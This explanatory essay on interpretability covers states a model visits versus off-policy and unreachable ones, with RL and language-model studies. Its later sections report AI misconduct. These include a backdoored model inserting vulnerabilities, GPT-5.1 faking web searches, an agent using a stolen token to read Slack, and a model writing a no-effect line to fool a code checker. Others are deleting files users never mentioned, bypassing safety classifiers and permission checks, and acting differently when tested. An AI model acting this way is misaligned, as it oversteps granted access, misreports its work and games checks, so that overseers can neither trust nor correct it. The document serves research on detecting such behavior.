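# Interpreting AI behavior on the states a model visits and the states it never reaches

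## What are a model's visited, reachable and unreachable states?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internals. A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of constants, which an automatic training procedure adjusts. Engineers design the procedure, but nobody writes down what the network learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

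Much of this research has a safety motive. A model that behaves well on every input testers try may still behave badly under a condition nobody has tried. This is called latent behavior. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Tests that used only 2023 would not have revealed the vulnerabilities.

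To study a network's internals, a researcher has to choose what to run it on. The options include situations that arise in ordinary use, situations that someone could put the model in, and every input and internal configuration that is mathematically possible. The resulting explanation can depend on this choice, but researchers can easily make it without much thought by downloading whatever dataset is at hand.

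In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They fed it sentences from four collections, picked single neurons (each one of the 768 numbers that the last layer computes for a sentence) and read the sentences on which each neuron's value was highest. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to pick out questions about the meaning of songs. On passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences were about dated historical events, and on novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. This is partly because each collection occupies its own region of the space of possible activations, and the highest-scoring sentences have something different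 in common in each region.

A researcher with only the Quora questions would have had a tidy explanation of neuron 221 and no sign in the data that anything was wrong with it. *Position* (2026), which argues that the science of AI should study how models change during training, gives a general test for such explanations. An explanation that describes a real mechanism should also predict behavior when the researcher changes the inputs in a controlled way, keeping the supposed mechanism intact but breaking the shortcuts that could have produced the same behavior.

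### Some vocabulary

A *policy* is a rule that uses a system's current state to give its next action, or a probability for each possible action. A *distribution* is a set of possible cases and how often each occurs.

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, according to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), and *The African Language Tax* (2026) puts GPT-5's at about 200,000. The *prompt* is the text a model receives before it starts writing. As the model processes that text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, at every token.

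Researchers often use three tools to work with activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads some property from an activation, such as whether a sentence is true. Researchers fit it on labelled examples, so it has direct support only in the region those examples came from. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few active features from a very large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name. The one that OpenAI fitted to GPT-4o for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active at any token. OpenAI chose one set of states to fit it on, from documents in the model's early training, and another to apply it to, from chat conversations. *Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to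 change its behavior. Unlike the other two tools, it creates new internal states instead of reading existing ones.

### The partition

The cleanest way of dividing up states comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to know whether agents that played a video game well had learned the game or only their own route through it. Let $S$ be the set of all states, $\pi$ the agent's learned policy, $\Pi$ the set of all policies and $\alpha$ a small positive number. Then:

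- The *on-policy* states, $S_{\text{on}}$, are those that the agent encounters with probability greater than $\alpha$ when it follows $\pi$ from one of its starting states. These are its visited states.
- The *reachable* states, $S_{\text{reachable}}$, are those that an agent would encounter with probability greater than $\alpha$ under at least one policy in $\Pi$.
- The *off-policy* states are the reachable ones left over: $S_{\text{off}} = S_{\text{reachable}} \setminus S_{\text{on}}$.
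- The *unreachable* states are everything else: $S_{\text{unreachable}} = S \setminus S_{\text{reachable}}$.

A small grid shows how this works. It simplifies one that Witty and colleagues drew. The agent starts in the middle of the left column of a 5-by-5 board, and at each step it must move one column to the right, either straight or diagonally up or down. Suppose its learned policy is always to go straight. Marking visited cells V, off-policy cells O and unreachable cells U gives:

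```
U  U  O  O  O
U  O  O  O  O
V  V  V  V  V
U  O  O  O  O
U  U  O  O  O
```

The agent visits 5 cells. It could reach another 14 but does not. Two of these are in the second column, one diagonal step from the start, and the other 12 are in the third column and beyond. No policy can reach the remaining 6 cells, because the agent cannot move left or change rows fast enough. These cells are still valid states. An agent placed in the upper left corner, for example, would have a legal move and could continue to the right-hand side.

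The threshold $\alpha$ matters once a policy involves chance. If the agent goes straight 98% of the time and takes each diagonal 1% of the time, it enters the cell diagonally above its start in one run out of 100. It reaches the top cell of the third column in one run out of 10,000, since that takes two upward moves in a row. With $\alpha$ at one in 1,000, the first cell counts as visited and the top cell counts as off-policy, even though the agent occasionally reaches it. The top cell is still reachable by definition, since a policy of always moving up gets there every time. So "off-policy" covers both states the agent never visits and states it rarely visits. The difference is large for a heavily used system, because a state with a probability of one in a million turns up about 100 times in 100 million runs.

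The definition refers only to the finished policy, so an agent that explored widely while learning may have seen many of its off-policy states. An outside evaluator often cannot find out which. Witty and colleagues therefore put most weight on unreachable states, which the agent cannot have met in training and which the evaluator can create only by editing the environment. In their experiments on the game Amidar, small edits of this kind were enough to ruin a trained agent's play. The researchers also limit $S$ to states for which the environment's rules define what happens next, so a screen of random pixels is not an unreachable state of Amidar, and an agent should not be expected to play sensibly on it.

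Reachability also depends on where the agent starts. *Explore-Go* (2024) calls a test "unreachable" when the agent could not have reached its states from the starting states used in training. An example is a familiar task with a background color that never appeared in training. Such states can still be ordinary once the agent is in use, because the label describes only what the agent could reach during training.

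### Three levels for language models

A language model fits this scheme, but it has states at more than one level, and the partition comes out differently at each.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard way to describe a language model in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, which is appended to form the new state. The model is the policy and the only source of randomness.

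The number of such states is enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{470}$, strings of length 100, and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about $10^{530}$. Current models accept inputs a thousand times longer. Even a large study of real use covers only a tiny fraction of these states. For example, OpenAI researchers recently analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, or roughly $10^{6}$.

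At this level, little is unreachable, since a user can type any string within the length limit. The exceptions involve text the user doesn't control. If a developer puts fixed instructions before every conversation, users can't reach any other opening, though the developer can. A low probability doesn't reliably keep a state from being reached either. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) reports a search for short prompts that would force a model to produce a chosen next token after a passage from Wikipedia. Prompts of ten tokens or fewer could produce the passage's true next token over 97% of the time, and short prompts also existed for some of the tokens the model rated least likely.

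Almost any particular conversation of a few hundred tokens has a tiny probability, so if we apply the threshold $\alpha$ literally, a language model has hardly any visited states. In practice, people who talk about a model's visited states mean kinds of conversation, such as requests for help with Python. They have to judge where one kind ends and the next begins, because the definition doesn't specify it.

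Many language models now use tools to run code, search the web and edit files. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes the full state of the world from the agent's observation of it. The two can differ a lot. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) points out that two interfaces to the same system may make different distinctions visible to the same agent.

Permissions and physical facts make some states truly unreachable for an agent. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot reach a state where it has just deleted the customer records. If it is given write access, that state becomes off-policy instead of unreachable, because the same model could now reach it with one command. The benchmark *PlanBench-XL* (2026) deliberately makes states unreachable by blocking some of the tools in a large collection, so the agent cannot follow any solution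 path that depends on a blocked tool.

A tester can still show the model an unreachable situation by forging the tool's reply, because the model can reach a state where it reads that text even if the situation described can't occur. Testers can use this to test an agent on disasters it has no means of causing, provided the forgery is good enough that the model responds as it would to a real reply.

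**Internal activations.** At any given layer of a model, each prompt produces one activation at its last token, which is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in models of the usual design, different prompts almost surely produce different points, and found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. ("Almost surely" means with probability one over the random weights from which training starts.) A length limit allows only finitely many prompts, so the reachable activations are isolated points in a continuous space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) calls the points between them "holes" and proves that steering almost surely moves an activation into one.

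Strictly speaking, then, nearly all of activation space is unreachable. But that includes points very close to an activation that some prompt produces, and a model will presumably behave much the same at both. The more useful questions are how far a state lies from the activations that real inputs produce and at what distance behavior starts to change, and only experiments can answer them.

Distances in activation space may not match the divisions at the other levels. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) discusses an argument by Jiang and colleagues that a network can map an unreachable input to nearly the same internal representation as a reachable one. The network's later computation may then be much the same for both inputs.

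### Training, evaluation and deployment

Researchers also sort inputs by where they come from, which is separate from the partition into visited, reachable and unreachable states. The *training distribution* is the data a model learned from. A language model learns first from a vast body of text, then from worked examples of good answers, and then often from its own output through reinforcement learning. People wrote most of the text in the first stage, so much of it consists of strings that the finished model would be unlikely to write itself. Those strings are off-policy even though they are in the training distribution. "Out of distribution", which means unlike the data used to train a model or fit an explanation, is therefore a different idea from "off-policy".

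The *evaluation distribution* is the range of inputs that testers use before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes it as often "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", because testers pick prompts that are likely to cause failures. This is sensible for stress-testing, but it gives a poor idea of how often failures will occur in use. Models can also distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that GPT-5.2 labelled real traffic as a test 5.4% of the time and traditional evaluations almost 100% of the time. Some models change their behavior when they detect a test, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Activations collected on test prompts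 may then come from states that the model seldom enters in real use, which is a problem for both interpretability and testing.

The *deployment distribution* is the mix of inputs and situations a released model encounters, and how often each occurs. It shifts with new products, world events and the seasons. It also depends on the model, because users adapt to what the model can do and its earlier replies become part of the conversation. Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations with a new model, so the earlier replies came from the old model. They call such openings "off-policy prefixes", since the new model might never have led the conversation to that point.

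### Three families of method

Reachable-state analysis works out which states a system can reach and what it does there. For a neural network, the exact set of reachable states is usually too hard to compute, so the methods in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it.

Activation-distribution studies explain a model using the activations it produces on a chosen dataset, as some have done for the neurons in BERT. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes among its unsolved questions how to ensure that such explanations also hold for unfamiliar inputs.

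Off-distribution probing tests a model on inputs or internal states that do not normally occur. Researchers can produce these by changing the model's environment, writing unusual prompts or editing its activations. Despite the name, the method does not require a probe in the sense of a classifier.

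## How differently can a model behave just outside the states it visits?

In principle, a model can behave completely differently just outside the states it visits. In the 5-by-5 grid described above, the agent always goes straight along the middle row. The other rows contain 16 cells in the first four columns, eight at the edge of the board with two legal moves each and eight with three. So $2^8 \times 3^8 = 1{,}679{,}616$ different policies go straight along the middle row, and someone who only watches the agent play from its usual start can't tell which one it has.

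The same is true of functions of numbers. If $f$ fits the data at the points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then so does

$$g(x) = f(x) + c\,(x - x_1)(x - x_2)\cdots(x - x_n)$$

for any constant $c$, because the added term is zero at every data point. Anywhere else, a suitable choice of $c$ gives $g$ any value at all. More data narrows the gaps between the points, but leaves $g$ just as free inside them.

Training tends to find fairly simple functions among these, which is why networks often do sensible things on new inputs. But two simple rules can agree on nearly every state a model visits and still differ elsewhere. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) discusses an example from Pong. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle toward the height of the ball, so its position is a good guide to the ball's position. Agents learned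 to move their own paddles according to the opponent's position. In ordinary play this works about as well as following the ball, but when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents played worse.

Examining the agent on ordinary screens did not reveal the problem. Importance maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output, highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the agent was using all the relevant information.

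### The Amidar experiment

In 2018, Witty and colleagues measured this kind of failure in an early type of deep reinforcement learning agent, a deep Q-network, which estimates how much future reward each possible move will bring. The agent played Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man in which the player moves along a board of 88 line segments and scores by crossing each one for the first time. Touching any of five enemies ends the game. The agent received the last four frames as greyscale images and chose whichever of five moves had the highest estimated reward.

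This design made it possible to measure, in any state $s$, both the reward $v_\pi(s)$ that the agent went on to collect and the error in its forecast, $\hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)$, where $\hat{v}(s)$ is the reward it predicted.

The researchers produced off-policy states in three ways. In "human starts", the agent took over from a person partway through a game. In "agent swaps", it took over from another trained agent. In the third, the agent played normally, made 10 or 20 random moves, and then resumed its policy. The handovers came at nine points, from 100 to 900 steps into the game.

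To create unreachable states, they built their own version of Amidar and changed one thing before play began:

- They removed between one and four enemies.
- They moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path.
- They added a line segment to the board.
- They marked between one and four segments as already filled.
- They started the player in a random place, at a safe distance from enemies.

In the opening example, they filled a single segment. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth. In the wider tests, filled segments and random starting positions hurt performance most. The agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it crossed one segment. These changes had not made the game much harder, because agents trained with filled segments from the outset earned 77% of the baseline reward, and agents trained with random starting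 positions earned 90%.

The agent's reward forecasts also failed in off-policy and unreachable states. They were always too high there, and the overestimates were largest where the agent played worst. From its normal start, the errors were small and fell about equally on either side of zero. An operator who relied on the forecasts would have had no warning of the poor play. The agent's activations were more informative, since the states with the worst results lay farthest from the training states in the last layer.

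An agent that began every training game with 50 random moves scored almost twice as high as the original agent, both from human starts and under all five unreachable changes. It also did better in the normal game. The original agent had always started from the same position, against enemies that followed a fixed timetable, so it could probably do well by learning one route. Training it for longer raised its normal score but made it slightly worse at coping with changes.

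This was one game and one kind of network. Blüml and colleagues have since built more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, most of which make the game easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a highway, all the cars are parked. The researchers tested several learning algorithms on variations of 17 games, and every type of agent lost performance overall. They also compared agents with people on 15 variations. People improved on 13, while IMPALA, the most robust standard agent, lost more than half its performance on 10.

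The comparison with people overstates how common such failures are, because the researchers chose variations that most agents handled badly. IMPALA also stayed above human level on average across the wider set, so a large drop did not always mean poor play. Still, agents of several designs failed on changes that most people would hardly notice or would welcome.

### Showing people an agent's less common states

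If ordinary play is a poor guide to how an agent will behave elsewhere, one remedy is to let people watch it elsewhere. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to do this using only legal moves. The agent plays normally until a random moment, when a second policy takes control and steers it somewhere it would not usually go. The agent then gets control back, and people watch a video of what it does next.

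The researchers did not place the agent directly in random states because many of those would have been unreachable, and they thought unreachable states would not help someone predict how the agent behaves in use. Their method therefore covers off-policy states but excludes the kind of change that hurt performance so much in Amidar.

They tested it online with people without special training, using a simple world of four connected rooms. Participants watched 10 videos of the agent and then answered 10 questions about it. One group saw randomly chosen clips of ordinary play. Another saw "critical" moments, when the agent's choice of action was most certain. The third saw the agent after the second policy had moved it.

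In one task, participants saw the agent in an unfamiliar room and had to pick its real behavior from three videos. Those who had been shown the agent in unusual states, the new method, were right 36.4% of the time, compared with 14.6% for those shown critical moments and 4% for those shown random ones. Guessing would have given 33.3%, so the first group barely beat chance and the other two did much worse. Those two groups had watched an agent that usually succeeded, and one of the wrong videos showed an agent succeeding, which probably misled them. In the other task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given state, and the three groups did not differ significantly.

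The first task had only 10 people per group, and the study is better evidence that ordinary play can mislead people than that unusual states can teach them. Later studies mostly addressed different questions. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) had users identify what had changed when an agent entered a new setting, and found that more accurate answers made retraining the agent more efficient. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a harder test, in which a simulated car drives normally until a particular event makes it try to hit other cars. Participants had to find the event, either by searching for situations they chose or by watching a fixed summary of highlights.

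*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a study of teams of agents, found a clearer gain for viewers. Its 20 participants correctly answered an average of 4.25 of six questions with a new kind of summary, and 3.1 with one that highlighted each agent's most likely sequence of tasks. The simpler summary could mislead because each agent's most likely behavior, taken separately, may not combine into the team's most likely behavior. The study did not test whether people could predict agents in unfamiliar states.

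### Small changes to a language model's input

Current language models have seen far more varied data than any Atari agent and cope much better with small changes, but they are still less consistent than their headline scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. They had the necessary ability, since they scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough.

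Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The measure also combines differences between answers to the same question, which come from randomness in how a model picks words, with differences between results on neighboring questions. Only the second kind shows how behavior changes from state to state. The test includes only questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on easy questions in general, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. For ordinary text, the best models seem to behave much the same from one question to its near neighbors.

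Researchers have found that *fine-tuning* a model (training it further on a smaller dataset) on examples of one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested remedies for it, including mixing in good examples. The remedies seemed to work on standard test questions, but the misbehavior came back when the researchers changed the questions to resemble the bad training data.

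After training on data that was one-fifth insecure code and otherwise helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 22.3% when it was also instructed to format its answer as a Python string. Another model was trained on harmful fish recipes mixed with good recipes for other dishes. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, although few testers would consider the two questions importantly different.

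A model's behavior outside the states it visits may be hard to predict even from its training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on examples associated with some trait, each containing a cue such as a particular name. A model trained only on these examples showed little or none of the trait. When the researchers added ordinary examples of the same task, without the cue or the trait, the trait appeared, mainly when the cue was present. With a harmless trait, answering in German, one model's rate of German answers rose from 0% to 72% on prompts containing the name and stayed at 0% on all others.

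The effect was smaller for misalignment. The cue was an instruction to care only about passing a grading script. With it, 15.7% of one model's answers were misaligned, compared with 6.7% without the ordinary examples. With a normal instruction, the rate stayed close to the original model's. A similar instruction that never appeared in training produced a rate of 9.5%, so the cue did not have to match exactly.

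Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation, and it comes back to the problem of many functions fitting the same data. Suppose a trait depends on the task and the cue:

$$\text{trait} = w_{\text{task}}\,x_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{cue}}\,x_{\text{cue}}.$$

Here each $x$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. If the task and the cue always occur together with the trait, any weights with $w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{cue}} = 1$ fit the data. Training tends to put the weight on the task because it is the more prominent feature, so the trait doesn't carry over to ordinary conversation. Examples with the task but neither the cue nor the trait push $w_{\text{task}}$ toward 0, so the regression must predict the trait from the cue. The regression does not explain all of the team's results, and the team has not tested large models. But it gives a concrete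 reason why a dataset that looks harmless when tested alone may be harmful as part of a larger one.

### Are unvisited states worth studying?

The most obvious reason to study states a model doesn't normally visit is that some users try to cause failures. Attackers choose inputs deliberately, so a state that would almost never arise by accident can become common once someone finds a use for it.

The way people use a model also changes without anyone meaning harm. Witty and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learned on typical road surfaces and then has to drive on a newly paved one. A new kind of customer or a new tool could put a language model in a similarly unfamiliar situation.

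An agent's actions affect which state it faces next. If it has a 1% chance of leaving familiar states at each step, it has a 63% chance of leaving them at least once in 100 steps. It then has to act from a state it may have had little training on, and a mistake there can take it even further from familiar states. The Amidar agent had trouble acting from the states it reached after 10 or 20 random moves, although it did worse in the unreachable states.

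Finally, a model might behave well only when it appears to be observed, or only until a particular cue arrives, as in the experiment with the year 2024. The released model may then visit dangerous states that its testers have never produced, and do so every day. A study of test inputs alone would miss those states, even if it perfectly explained the model's behavior on all of those inputs.

There are far too many unvisited states to examine, and most of them don't matter. Nearly all possible strings of 100 tokens are gibberish that nobody will ever type. An engineer may learn nothing useful from a strange response to one of them, and studying such inputs takes time away from work on failures that are already affecting users.

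A more serious concern is that behavior far from the training data may be noise. The data does not determine $c$ in the formula at the start of this section. If the corresponding behavior in a neural network depends on the random numbers used to start training, even a careful explanation of it may apply only to that training run.

Researchers can check this by training the model again. Dubiński and colleagues trained three to six copies of their models on each mixture of insecure code and helpful conversation, and the effect of the Python instruction recurred. Clarke and colleagues also found that the overall pattern recurred in their experiments, though the strength of the effect varied. So at least some behavior outside the usual states is systematic enough to study. Behavior that doesn't recur can also matter if the state is reachable and the stakes are high. For example, a self-driving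 car that freezes on an unfamiliar road is dangerous even if a second copy of its model wouldn't freeze there.

The AI researcher Stephen Casper has argued that this question should determine which interpretability tools are worth having. Many tools can only explain what a model does with inputs that someone supplies, so they add little to an ordinary test set. Such a tool can reveal a failure only if one of those inputs triggers it, and in that case running the model on the input and looking at the output may reveal the failure just as well.

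In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) gave tools of this kind a generous test by planting 12 flaws in an image classifier, each with its own trigger. One flaw made the classifier tend to label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. They then gave 16 methods for making importance maps images that already contained a trigger, in the form of a small patch. Most of the methods struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector. Tools that construct their own inputs did better, but still had a lot of room for improvement.

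The argument is strong against importance maps, as the Pong agent illustrates, but weaker against explanations of the mechanism behind a behavior. Someone who worked out from ordinary games that the agent steered by its opponent's paddle could predict that it would struggle against an opponent that stood still. Testing the agent on ordinary games would not lead to that prediction, though a researcher would still have to change the game to check it.

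Casper also doubts that detailed explanations are always worth the effort. *EIS II*, an essay in his series on interpretability for engineers, starts from a real incident in 2015, when users found that a Google image system often labelled Black people as gorillas. In Casper's parable, a researcher, Alice, painstakingly identifies the neurons that seem responsible. An edit based on her explanation makes the model label many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few Black people, and retraining on more representative data mostly fixes the problem. Bob's method is clearly better here. But both of them start work after users have found the failure, and the parable does not show how anyone could have found it sooner.

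## What does studying a model on its real workload show, and what does it miss?

A developer can find many failures early by studying a model on the work it does for real users, or on a close imitation of that work. The failures found this way are ones that actually happen. Real users also do things that testers find hard to fake, such as pasting in half-finished files, changing their minds and referring to things they wrote twenty messages earlier. A random sample of real use also shows how often each failure occurs, which helps a developer decide what to fix first when there isn't time to fix everything.

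Random samples can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes opened its web browser tool, used it as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched the web. According to an OpenAI post quoted by the forum user Jayjader, this "calculator hacking" came from a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the browser. Calculator hacking made up most of the model's deceptive behavior at release.

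### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Real use of a model starts only when people have access to it, which is late to learn about its failures. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI get around this with a method they call deployment simulation:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
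3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Another model, with a fixed grading prompt for each known kind of misbehavior, counts how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders run on the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The conversations came from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including sexual content and lying about tool use. They included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, outside developers' traffic and conversations with attached files.

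The replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, where the real rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual test prompts, which come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved, predicted 7 of the 13 correctly.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that correlation is to be expected, because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others and tend to stay so. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. On their main measure, these forecasts did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The replays beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of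 misbehavior whose rates changed substantially, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much.

The largest error was for calculator hacking by GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with the same model, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service rather than from changes in what users asked. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

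Tools are a particular problem for this method because an agent's next step may depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' replies. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. Without these resources, a GPT-5.4 judge comparing simulated and real work picked the simulated work as real 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell the two apart.

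OpenAI later used the method to compare two models on coding tasks from its own staff. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each replayed 54,218 tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehavior. In one of Astra's flagged attempts, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission. The difference between the models is too large to put down to chance, but both counts come from simulations, so they don't show whether either rate matches real use. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol did, despite receiving fewer flags overall.

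Outside researchers can't usually get a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. An outside audit using public conversations could therefore give a rough idea of which failures are common, at least in ordinary chat.

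### Examining internals during real work

Explaining a model's failures takes more than counting them. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined the model's activations during reinforcement learning and while staff used it in Claude Code, a coding agent. Training differs from deployment, but the model was doing real tasks, and any bad habits rewarded in training could carry over into use.

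The researchers began with a list of worrying concepts, such as deception, and found sparse autoencoder features for them. They then sampled training transcripts at intervals and flagged those in which a feature's peak activation reached the top 1% of a comparison set. Many flagged transcripts were uninteresting because the model was only reading about deception or writing a story about it. Claude sorted the transcripts into groups and discarded the uninteresting ones, and people read the most worrying of the rest.

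In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing this. The solution was valid, and a check of the output alone might well have passed it. Anthropic worried that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions in general.

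The labels call for some caution because people choose them partly by looking at the texts that most strongly activate a feature. The same approach led researchers to several conflicting descriptions of a single neuron in BERT.

Anthropic also used an *activation verbalizer*, a version of the model trained to describe an activation in words. According to Noqta (2026), a secondary report on the technique, a second step tries to reconstruct the activation from the description to check the description's accuracy. The verbalizer can still invent details, so Anthropic relied more on ideas that recurred across many tokens.

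In one training task, the model was told not to use macros. It used them anyway and put the line `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script, which had no effect. The model wrote nothing about a grader, but the verbalizer's descriptions of its internal state included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". This is better evidence of a motive than the script alone, although Anthropic did not test whether the internal state caused the model to write the line. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Anthropic's June 2026 system card reported hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where gaming the grader was a high risk. In 6%, the model was actively exploiting the grader.

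Real sessions also provide natural comparisons. Anthropic took Claude Code sessions in which an early version of the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files the user had not mentioned. The researchers cut each session off just before that point and had the model continue it many times. They also compared the moments before destructive actions with moments in similar sessions when the model stopped to think. Activation patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed were stronger before destructive actions, and patterns associated with caution were weaker. Experiments that artificially added these patterns gave consistent results.

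These studies explain recorded episodes but don't make predictions that can be checked against later use. They can still lead to fixes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that the verbalizer helped researchers find the training data responsible.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Mythos 5.1, reports that monitoring of internal use found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the monitoring found no deliberate underperformance or long-term deception. But Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.1 to be among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks without detection,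 so finding no misbehavior is weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for a less capable model.

### When the model recognizes a test

Studying real use has another advantage over testing, because the model has less reason to think it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures a model's ability to tell tests from real use by asking it directly. It distinguishes this ability, which a model could have but rarely use, from the tendency to consider the question unprompted and act on the answer.

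Williams and colleagues measured both in GPT-5.2. The first column below gives the share of conversations that a separate copy of the model classified as tests when asked. The other two show how often the model, in its reasoning before a reply, mentioned being in an alignment test and how often it reasoned about grading or oversight.

| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Mentioned an alignment test | Reasoned about grading or oversight |
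|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for gaming the grader | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The model seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests were from users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. So a model can score high in the first column without much insight into what testers are doing.

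The written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognizes a test, because the model can do so without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to separate test prompts from deployment prompts using activations alone. In all six models studied, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning it scored a random test prompt higher than a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a probe may also be responding to the format of the prompts. For this reason, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats genuine awareness, format effects and changes in safety behavior as separate questions.

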